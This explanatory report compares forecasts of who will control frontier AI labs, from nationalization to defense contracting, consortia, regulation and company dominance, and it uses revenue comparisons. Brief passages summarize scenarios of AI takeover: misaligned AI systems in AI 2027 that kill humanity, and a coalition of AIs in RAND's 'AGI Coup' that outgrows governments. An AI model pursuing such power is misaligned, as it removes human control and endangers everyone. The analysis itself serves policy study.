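# Who will control the companies that build AGI? Rival forecasts of state–lab relations

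## What are the possible end states, and how do they differ?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. No government owns any of these three, and all of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about how long governments will leave that work in private hands. They predict different end states, meaning settled divisions of ownership and control between governments and labs around the time that someone builds AGI. Some expect nationalization, in which the state takes over the ownership and direction of a lab or of its AGI work. Others expect the labs to become defense contractors, join governments in a shared project, remain private companies under general rules, or grow too powerful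 for governments to restrain.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models when it is developed, so a lab that stops improving its models no longer counts as a frontier developer. Lawmakers need something easier to measure, such as computing power. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) explains that such thresholds are appealing because regulators can count computing power before training, but often learn what a model can do only after training or even after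 release.

AGI has no agreed test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with ten groups of abilities from human intelligence testing. Other definitions are based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or how much paid labor it replaces. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that generative systems were already AGI because they outperformed educated adults on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considers, only the performance-based family supports the claim. Contracts and regulations can depend on the term, so whoever defines it also determines when their clauses take effect. The dispute also makes the deadline for every forecast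 about end states unclear, since two observers could agree on who controls the labs in 2028 and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Governments worry most about a model's weights, the parameters that training produces and that a computer needs to turn a user's input into an output. RAND cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore avoid nearly all of the cost and run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A lab can keep its weights private, grant limited access, or let anyone download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights after their release. A developer can always open a closed model later, a step that the *Frontier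 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls "one-directional."

A government that regards such a model as a potential weapon has an interest in who holds its weights. It may also have to help guard them, because a company alone may not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded that the strictest protection for the know-how behind the models would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Companies might be unable to do some of this without government help. The study also suggests a limit on what a state could gain by seizing a server. Know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms also halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given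 level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who trains an equivalent model two years later needs about an eighth of the original computing power. Holding one set of weights is therefore worth much less to a state than having the loyalty of the team that will train the next model.

### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of nationalization in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the US government becomes convinced that AGI will decide the military balance after models automate office work and the first frightening demonstrations occur, such as a system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. The leading labs then merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress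 appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought that private companies could not keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. As of May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), the labs had not merged and the government had not set up such a project under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, though the forecast's deadline has not yet passed.

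Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be literal nationalization, and that the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture among labs, cloud companies and the government. His forecast could come true under any of these three arrangements, which have different owners and different people in charge, so comparing it with rival forecasts requires narrower categories.

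### Five end states

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the most complete form of nationalization could work, with the US government bringing AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Technical teams would report upward at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a predetermined list. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what existing systems may do. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

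Barnett and Scher (2025) mention three ways the state could reach this point: a takeover of existing developers, a separate government project, or a public-private partnership. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a global halt to frontier AI. They add that a partnership might begin with the modest aim of keeping the country ahead and become fully national once the government wants a decisive advantage over everyone else.

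A defense prime contractor is a private company that contracts directly with the military for major systems and depends heavily on that customer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis, argues that the United States is more likely to end up near this arrangement than with outright state ownership. The labs would stay in private hands but acquire security clearances, classified links to agencies, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. A lab that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers, and sells only a little to the Pentagon, would be an ordinary supplier rather than a prime contractor because, unlike Lockheed Martin, it could do without the Pentagon's business.

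In a public-private consortium, companies and government share both resources and governance, and in some designs the government appoints directors. This differs from contracting because the government has a vote on what the project builds, rather than only deciding what to buy. Belfield proposes an international consortium of companies and allied governments, led by the US, that would concentrate frontier training runs at sites with extensive security. It would begin as a pilot, expand depending on the results, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He argues for it partly on financial grounds, since he expected frontier training by 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and partly on grounds of legitimacy, since other countries might find a shared project less threatening than one that belongs to a single company or state.

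Under arm's-length regulation, the government sets and enforces general rules but doesn't own, direct or depend on the companies. SB 53 is a mild example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it requires frontier developers to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents. Belfield describes a stricter path that starts with advance notice of training runs, adds audits of data centers, and ends with a "release gate", where a regulator authorizes or blocks a model based on independent tests. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible story in which a light-touch approach stays stable, because they expect governments to want more say as AI becomes important to armies and economies. That argument applies more to hands-off policy than to regulation in general, since a release gate already gives a government considerable say while leaving the companies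 private.

Company dominance is the end state in which labs steer the government or hold power that it cannot effectively check. Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that, if private labs developed superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), individual chief executives would have the power to overthrow the US government, and he gave this as a reason for putting the government in charge first. Labs could also become dominant without a coup. Officials who rely on a lab's models for their own work, and on its staff to explain what those models do, may be unable to enforce the rules they have written. Such a country would have the same statutes and private shareholders as one with arm's-length regulation, and the difference would show when the government tried to refuse something a lab badly wanted.

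### Ownership and control

A government can get much of what it wants from an AI company without nationalizing it. It is therefore useful to compare end states by who holds each decision right, meaning the power to make a given choice about a model, such as who trains, holds, releases or uses it, regardless of who owns the company. The Cairo Review frames the whole dispute in terms of these rights and treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum.

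Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example of state control without ownership. The Defense Production Act allows the president to compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and to control the distribution of the materials they need. A president who directed the supply of advanced chips to a government project could effectively ban frontier training everywhere else, while the labs' shareholders kept all their shares. Whether that would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed. A state can also have ownership without control if its shares carry no vote, or if the managers of a company it owns are the only people who understand the product. "Soft nationalization" refers to movement along this continuum, in which state control grows through many policy levers without full ownership. It could stop at more than one of the five end states.

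The table compares the end states in their pure forms.

| | Nationalization | Defense contractor | Public-private consortium | Arm's-length regulation | Company dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | The state owns the lab or its AGI work | Private shareholders | Members keep their own companies and share the joint project | Private shareholders | Private shareholders, perhaps a few founders |
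| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Chiefly the military customer | Governments and companies together | Investors and commercial customers | Investors and customers, including governments with no other supplier |
| Who holds the weights? | A government project at secure sites | The company, often with copies on classified government systems | The joint body, at shared secure sites | The company | The company |
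| Who has release authority? | The government | The government for military versions, the company for most civilian ones | The joint board | The company, unless the law gives a regulator a release gate | The company |
| Who sets limits on use? | The government, by law and by order | Both sides, by contract | The founding agreement and the joint board | Lawmakers set a minimum and the company may add to it | The company |
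| Who can dismiss the leadership? | The president or a responsible official | The company's board; the government can only withdraw work or clearances | The joint board or the member governments | The company's board and shareholders | Whoever controls the company's votes |

Custody of the weights tends to override the other answers. A lab that serves its model from its own computers can watch for forbidden uses and cut off the user. Once a copy runs on a classified network that the lab cannot inspect, the lab depends on the government to keep to the limits in the contract. The row on dismissal matters because a government that dislikes a contractor's chief executive can threaten the company's income, a threat that is much weaker if the company has a hundred million other customers than if it has only a few.

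### One model under five regimes

Suppose a lab finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, thousands at a time. Defenders could use it to repair the flaws, and attackers could use it to exploit them. Someone has to decide, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in 2026, whether to withhold the model, lend it to the organizations that maintain critical software, give it to an intelligence agency, sell access to the public, or publish the weights. Publishing the weights is the only one of these choices that can't be undone.

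In a nationalized project, the company no longer takes part in the decision. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, engineers report the capability to the board, designated executive-branch officials, and separate audit and risk teams. For emergencies, the design borrows from CRITIC, a system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The board decides whether the model gets wider permissions, and the executive decides what the state does with it. Software makers learn about flaws in their products if the government chooses to tell them, and it has reason to hesitate because the National Security Agency both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones.

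If the company is a defense contractor, its control over the model depends largely on its contract. The government has probably paid for the offensive capability or claimed priority over it, so officials decide which agencies receive it, and secrecy rules keep that version off the market. The company may still sell a version that only repairs code. Aschenbrenner points to Boeing, which can sell stealth fighters only to the government but develops and sells civilian jets freely. The comparison is limited because a fighter and an airliner are different machines, while the model that repairs flaws and the model that exploits them may be the same weights with different safeguards. The company and the government would have to argue over where one product ends and the other begins.

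A consortium would put the question to its joint board. Company directors might press for revenue and the government's directors for a period of secret use, while any allied governments would want their own hospitals and power grids patched before the news became public. The voting rules would determine the outcome, since a simple majority could release the model commercially in a month, while a government veto could withhold it for a year.

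Under arm's-length regulation, the lab acts first. If the law resembles SB 53, the lab consults its own written framework, decides what to do, and reports any serious safety incident to the authorities. If the law includes Belfield's release gate, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before the lab releases the model. Neither law lets the regulator order the lab to build an offensive version for the military.

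If a company dominates, its chief executive makes the decisions, and the government learns about the model as a customer would. The lab might give early access to agencies that have treated it well and make others wait. Officials could object, but they would depend on the lab, because no other organization could tell them which of their own systems were open to attack.

Any of the five end states could result in a model that is available only to a short list of trusted organizations, so it would be hard to tell from the list alone who was in control.

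### Why mixtures are likely

The government and a lab can easily divide decision rights between them, so the real arrangement will probably be a mixture. One lab can run a classified model as a contractor and sell a public model under general regulation, using the same researchers for both. The Cairo Review adds a practical reason for officials to stop short of ownership. The labs are tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could resolve quickly. Governments can instead require reports for early warning and buy military versions of models. On this view, seizure becomes a serious option only after such measures fail or a crisis intervenes. This reasoning is sound as long as officials have time to escalate in steps, but The Cairo Review concedes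 that a sudden jump in capability could take that time away.

Besides labs and governments, a handful of very large cloud companies also matter, because frontier labs depend on them for training, deployment and security monitoring. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies may become a kind of regulator, as when Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. In this arrangement, the lab owns the weights but another company owns the machines that store them, and none of the five pure forms accounts for that split.

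Government shareholdings are a policy tool that could be used in any of the end states, not only nationalization. The Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel without turning it into a government department. A controlling stake in a lab could be used to nationalize it. A small stake could secure a military supplier, provide a consortium's founding capital, or be held by a public fund as a passive investment in a regulated industry. It could also strengthen company dominance by giving the treasury a reason to protect the lab's share price from the government's own regulators.

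Government review of new models is similarly ambiguous. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day process for US labs to give the federal government access to models before release, and rejected any licensing requirement. The same tests could serve a regulator, a military buyer or the board of a consortium, and a dominant company could undergo them and release the model anyway. The end state depends on what happens when reviewers object to a release and the lab wants to go ahead.

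## What have forecasters predicted, and why?

In August 2024, Cheng and Katzke proposed the term "soft nationalization." They predicted that national security worries would keep pushing the US government to add partial measures, and that it would take full ownership only as a last resort. The June 2026 order on voluntary testing is roughly the kind of measure they expected. They were arguing against Aschenbrenner's forecast, published two months earlier, of a single government project.

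### Gradual control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke sorted the government's options into thirteen groups, each with mild and drastic versions. Many have precedents in other industries. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government gained power over the boards and executives of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

| Group of levers | A mild version | A drastic version |
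|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on a lab's operations | Permanent officials inside the lab |
| Management | Advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports of large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor |
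| Uses | Reports of misuse | A federal agency that decides every use |
| Computing power | A register of chips | State ownership of major computing clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers |
| Research | Secrecy for selected findings | State ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Mock attacks on labs by government agencies |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal power to switch off a running system |
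| Shareholding | A stake of 10–25% | A full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons why the government would probably stop short of a full takeover. First, American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and would fear losing that lead if a takeover ended the competition. Second, a takeover would meet enormous practical, legal and political resistance, since several labs are part of companies worth more than $1 trillion whose long-term plans depend on AI. Third, the government could probably meet its security needs by combining milder measures, with much smaller downsides.

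The argument about resistance applies to some labs more than others. Google DeepMind is hard to separate from Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, so a government could buy either without also acquiring unrelated businesses. The argument that governments have easier ways to influence labs is stronger because it would hold even if the legal obstacles disappeared.

Three invented scenarios show how the levers might combine. In the low-control scenario, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, places liaison officers in the labs, and pays for joint research. In the medium-control scenario, the government receives intelligence in late 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. It then requires labs to devote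 substantial resources to military work, demands security clearances, and puts representatives on company boards.

Only the high-control scenario, set in 2035, includes a full takeover. A biotech startup's method for designing vaccines also makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys all the company's shares, employs its staff, and bans similar research elsewhere. Because the company is small and has one dangerous technique, even this scenario doesn't show how the state would absorb a frontier lab with millions of customers. Cheng and Katzke didn't claim that any of the three scenarios was likely.

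An early critic objected that Cheng and Katzke were treating AI as an ordinary technology. The critic argued that if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, they would find ways around the legal and economic problems and impose full nationalization or something practically identical. Cheng and Katzke replied that the government could control frontier AI without owning it. In their view, the government mainly wants control over areas such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology, and could get that while leaving most civilian products alone. They also thought that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and would try many of the milder measures in the meantime.

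Their reply is persuasive for dangers that officials can identify in advance, such as the sale of a hacking tool to a hostile state. It is weaker if officials fear that a lab will lose control of its own system, because they would then want to direct the research itself. If the government did that through liaison officers and board seats, it would have nationalized the lab in all but legal ownership, and the two sides would disagree mostly about terminology.

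Another reader pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated without being softly nationalized, and that government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly count as soft nationalization. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term doesn't fit many of the individual policy levers. This makes their forecast difficult to test. If every reporting rule counts as soft nationalization, the forecast would almost certainly come true, whether the labs became defense contractors or were only regulated at arm's length.

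Paul Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review, published in summer 2026, makes a more testable prediction because it gives the order in which the government would use its levers. In the first stage, visibility, the government learns what the labs are building by requiring reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 order on AI began this stage by using the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. In the second stage, conditional permission, officials gain access to training runs, restrict the release of weights, and have a say over models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. In the third stage, operational integration, labs develop classified models, come to depend on military and intelligence contracts, and receive priority for chips and power. Triolo expects a formal takeover only if these measures fail, or after a crisis.

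Events have not followed this order very closely. By June 2026, according to reports that The Cairo Review cites, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency. Such work belongs to the third stage, but the new federal process for testing models before release, which belongs to the first, was still voluntary. The stages may be better understood as three kinds of control that can grow at different speeds.

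Triolo thinks soft nationalization is already underway and may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which Triolo interprets as early contingency planning. But he also thinks the process could slow, because each new power Washington gains to delay or restrict American models gives foreign customers another reason to choose Chinese models that they can download and keep.

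### A merger under emergency powers

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors, describes a much faster route to state control. It follows a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, to two endings. In one, the AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend, but people realize this only after putting them in charge of everything. The AI systems eventually kill all humans with a bioweapon. The government's earlier decisions about who should own the labs make no difference by then.

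In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the US government concentrates computing power, brings in outside oversight and combines the leading projects. The president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Outside researchers join the safety work, and the developers switch to a design that lets people read the AI's reasoning and catch bad intentions early. They then build a superintelligence that serves senior OpenBrain and government officials, giving them "power over the fate of humanity," in the words of the summary on the AI 2027 website.

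One of the scenario's authors told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the committee in control includes company chief executives and government officials, in particular the president. Of the five end states, this is closest to a public-private consortium, although the president creates it with emergency powers rather than by negotiation. The five trailing companies would experience it as a seizure, but OpenBrain could benefit. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* describes the story as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, in which the government liquidates a company's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. Forced consolidation could therefore be a step toward company dominance if the officials on the committee cannot overrule the executives.

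Kokotajlo and Lifland describe much of the scenario as guesswork, though informed by extensive research and interviews. They also point out that Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario four years earlier that "aged remarkably well," and that Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. Their record is a good reason to take their view of AI progress seriously, but it is weaker evidence about how a president would use an emergency law against five large companies, because forecasters have had few comparable cases to predict.

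### RAND's eight futures

In the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues described eight scenarios without trying to predict which would happen. They reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose futures with large consequences over the most probable ones, and warned that their interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have given too much weight to technical factors.

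The scenarios differ in whether AGI development is centralized, with one actor in the lead, or spread among several. They also differ in whether it strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or halts. These two factors affect each other, since export controls on chips can reduce the number of developers and a cheaper training method can increase it.

Two of the scenarios that favor the United States show most clearly why the government might intervene in AI labs. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads," companies and research labs in several countries develop AGI, and defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones. American companies can deploy the technology widely, while the US and its allies coordinate their rules and restrict adversaries' access to chips. In "The New '90s," AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. The US government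 decides to control AI development directly, in an unusually close partnership with American companies, and foreign competitors fall more than a year behind. Private labs are capable in both scenarios, but the government intervenes more in "The New '90s" because it expects widespread access to be destabilizing.

The other scenarios show that centralization and state ownership differ. "The AGI Coup" counts as centralized, although a few private companies build the systems. The companies rush, their safeguards fail, and a coalition of AIs ends up with more power than any government. In "The Wild Frontier," AGI is so cheap and widespread that states can't control who builds it, so taking over a leading lab would achieve little. In "Cold War 2," the US and China develop roughly equal systems at great expense, while in "Authoritarian Advantage," China pulls ahead because AGI suits centralized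 rule. In "The Corked Bottle," an accident leads to a treaty restricting development, which both powers quietly evade. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing," China is so afraid of falling permanently behind that it might threaten military action over Taiwan.

The government could also get involved to make up for a lack of private investment. Pavel and colleagues note that private companies lead American development for commercial reasons, and that the government might have to invest much more if AGI failed to make money for them. They cite an estimate that the US government spent $4.5 billion on AI in one year, while Microsoft alone expected to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single fiscal year. Most forecasts instead expect the state to get involved because the technology is frightening.

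### Predictions, scenarios and recommendations

These works make different kinds of claims, which is easy to miss when they are cited as rival predictions. Aschenbrenner made a forecast with a date. Cheng and Katzke, and Triolo, predicted a direction and judged one outcome more likely than another. *AI 2027* was a best guess at a detailed sequence of events, which can be useful even though the whole sequence is very unlikely to come true. The RAND scenarios have no probabilities attached, so direct government control doesn't have a one-in-eight chance just because it appears in one of the eight. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't estimate the odds of a centralized project either.

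Recommendations are less reliable than predictions as evidence about the future. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A," was "not a prediction, it's a recommendation." It assumes that the government adopts the recommended policies. Barnett and Scher both predict growing government involvement and call for a worldwide halt. They rate a US national project as carrying a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. These risks are reasons to oppose such a project, but they are weak evidence that it won't happen, because a government worried about China might accept them.

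Cheng and Katzke, Triolo, and Pavel and colleagues give no numerical probability that the US will nationalize a lab. Such a forecast would need a precise definition of nationalization. If a forecasting market defined it as federal ownership of most of a frontier lab's voting shares, the forced merger in *AI 2027* might count as a "no," even though the president had closed five competing projects. A forecaster could therefore give majority ownership a low probability and still expect near-total state control. If the market instead counted any federal veto over releases, an ordinary licensing law could produce a "yes."

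### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Cheng and Katzke set their only takeover in 2035, which gives officials years to try one policy tool after another. Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. A survey of AI researchers published in January 2024, which Pavel and colleagues cite, put the chance of machines automating all human tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. The milestones are different and the survey predates the models of 2025 and 2026, but someone who still expects full automation to take two decades has little reason to predict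 an emergency takeover this decade.

Policy exercises at RAND support the idea that time matters. In the sessions reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises show what people advise when they hold certain beliefs, but real officials would also have to consider courts, voters and donors.

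Rapid progress leads to nationalization only if officials notice it and are alarmed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that the labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so breakthroughs may catch governments unprepared. It adds that labs with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Fast progress could therefore leave companies dominant if officials react slowly, or lead to a government project if they are frightened early enough. Slower progress gives officials more time to build up control through reporting rules, contracts and restrictions on release.

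The government's level of fear is therefore the more important premise. Speed matters largely because it determines how long officials have to become afraid and what they can still do once they are. But even very frightened officials may not want to own a lab. Cheng and Katzke's critic assumed that enough fear would lead to nationalization or its equivalent, while Triolo expects officials to buy, restrict and direct what they need before considering a takeover. Ownership would be worth the trouble only if officials wanted something from a lab that they couldn't get by contract or order, such as the power to replace its leadership or stop its commercial work altogether.

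## Are frontier AI labs becoming defense contractors?

The United States buys its missiles and fighter jets from private companies and has a great deal of control over those companies without owning them. Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, expects frontier labs to end up in a similar position. They already sell to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but that alone doesn't make them defense prime contractors, since office furniture makers sell to those agencies too.

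### How a prime contractor works

A prime contractor signs directly with the military for a whole system, then hires and supervises the subcontractors that make the parts. One customer usually dominates its business. In its annual filing for 2024, Lockheed Martin attributed 73 percent of its sales to the US government, including 65 percent to the Pentagon. Another 26 percent came from foreign customers, partly through sales that the US government arranges, and about 1 percent from American commercial and other customers. The military also depends on its prime contractors. Pentagon officials counted 51 aerospace and defense primes in the 1990s and five in 2022, and only Lockheed Martin can deliver a new F-35 fighter.

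Weapons programs have their own lines in the defense budget and can last for decades, so a contractor can build a factory before the orders arrive. GovConWire reported that in January 2026 Lockheed Martin signed a framework agreement to raise production of its THAAD missile interceptors from 96 a year to about 400 over seven years. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* describes a similar agreement to triple output of the PAC-3 interceptor, and gives total sales of $75.0 billion for the year. The company's $194 billion order backlog was worth more than two and a half years of sales. Even this demand isn't fully guaranteed. When Lockheed Martin (2026) announced its annual results, chief executive Jim Taiclet said the company still had to settle the final PAC-3 contract with the Pentagon and Congress.

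Employees who do classified work for a company need security clearances, which the government normally gives only to citizens, and they work in approved buildings on separate networks. The company also needs its own clearance and must satisfy officials that foreign owners can't influence its classified work. Under acquisition rules, it must show the government its costs on large contracts awarded without competition, and the two sides negotiate a profit on top of those costs. Lockheed Martin's business segments earned an operating margin of 9.0 percent in 2025.

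The government also influences who may own a prime contractor and whom it may supply, and it has done so without holding shares. In 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives over dinner that shrinking budgets couldn't support them all, and a wave of mergers followed. Five years later, the government sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal. Weapons makers also need government permission to export, and Congress barred foreign sales of the F-22 fighter even to close allies.

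### What the government has bought from the labs

By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the amount it has legally committed can be far smaller. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling, for work it expected to end by July 2026.

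These were prototype agreements, which federal law exempts from most of the usual acquisition rules. The Pentagon uses them to attract companies that wouldn't reorganize their accounting for a small sale. If companies competed for the original award and the prototype succeeds, the military can give the same company a much larger production contract without a new competition. That is probably the most direct way for an agreement capped at $200 million to become a real weapons-style program.

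Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024. In November 2024 it announced that defense and intelligence agencies would get its Claude models through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, on Amazon's cloud. In that arrangement, Palantir was closer to being the prime contractor, and Anthropic supplied one important part.

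The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February 2026 over limits on military use. President Trump announced that every federal agency had to give up Anthropic's products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A March commentary in Fortune (2026) treated Anthropic's $200 million contract as finished after eight months, with OpenAI moving to fill the gap.

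If reports in The Cairo Review are right that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos in June, the break was less complete than the president's order suggests. Anthropic engineers also reportedly worked inside the agency. Defense contractors' staff routinely work at a customer's site, so Anthropic resembles a prime contractor in this respect.

An Anthropic engineer at the NSA differs from the government liaison officers whom Cheng and Katzke imagined inside the labs. The engineer works on the agency's problems and under its secrecy rules, but Anthropic pays the salary and can end the assignment. Secrecy may also divide the company, because engineers with clearances can't describe their work to colleagues without them, who may include the people deciding what the next model should be able to do.

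In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense law, Congress ordered a committee of senior defense officials to plan for AI systems up to and including AGI. The committee must estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the military would need, and set goals that officials can use in budgeting. Its report is due by January 31, 2027. The plan could lead to a budget line for frontier AI, but for now Congress has ordered only a study.

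The labs share few of a prime contractor's other obligations. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the lab has foreign state-linked investors, including Singapore's GIC and Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX. Such stakes don't necessarily rule out classified work if the investors lack control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company gets 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust can elect a majority of the board. The labs also face no export licensing system as settled as the one for missiles. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind it.

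### How much of the money comes from the government?

A simple measure of a company's dependence on government is the share of its revenue that comes from government. For Lockheed Martin, the US government's share was 73 percent in 2024. If that share held in 2025, the company's sales to the US government that year were about $55 billion.

*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's total revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Sacra, citing the amended filing of November 2, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will take in about $50.2 billion in 2026.

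The government's share is harder to determine. The best figures come from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026 and tied more than $150 million a year to existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Both numbers are forecasts made before the dispute had ended, and "public sector" may include customers other than the federal government, so the real shares are probably lower than those in the table.

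| | Lockheed Martin | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual revenue | $75.0 billion (2025) | About $50.2 billion (2026, estimated) |
| Government revenue | About $55 billion | About $0.5 billion |
| Government share | 73% | 1.0% |
| Pentagon revenue | About $49 billion | About $0.15 billion |
| Pentagon share | 65% | 0.3% |

Sacra notes from the filing that no single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. American accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer, so its direct purchases, including secret ones, should have totaled less than $3.3 billion. Purchases through a reseller such as a cloud company might not be counted, but a hidden intelligence contract large enough to make Anthropic comparable to Lockheed Martin is still very unlikely.

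The Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue has also been shrinking. The company's two-year 2025 agreement had a $200 million ceiling, an average of $100 million a year if fully spent. That is 2.2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, but only 0.2 percent of its estimated 2026 revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $200 million about every 26 hours. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion. The Pentagon would have provided about 1.5 percent of that even if it had spent the full ceiling of OpenAI's agreement in that one year.

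To get a share s of its revenue from the government, a lab would need defense sales of G = C × s / (1 − s), where C is its revenue from all other customers. Anthropic's C is about $49.7 billion.

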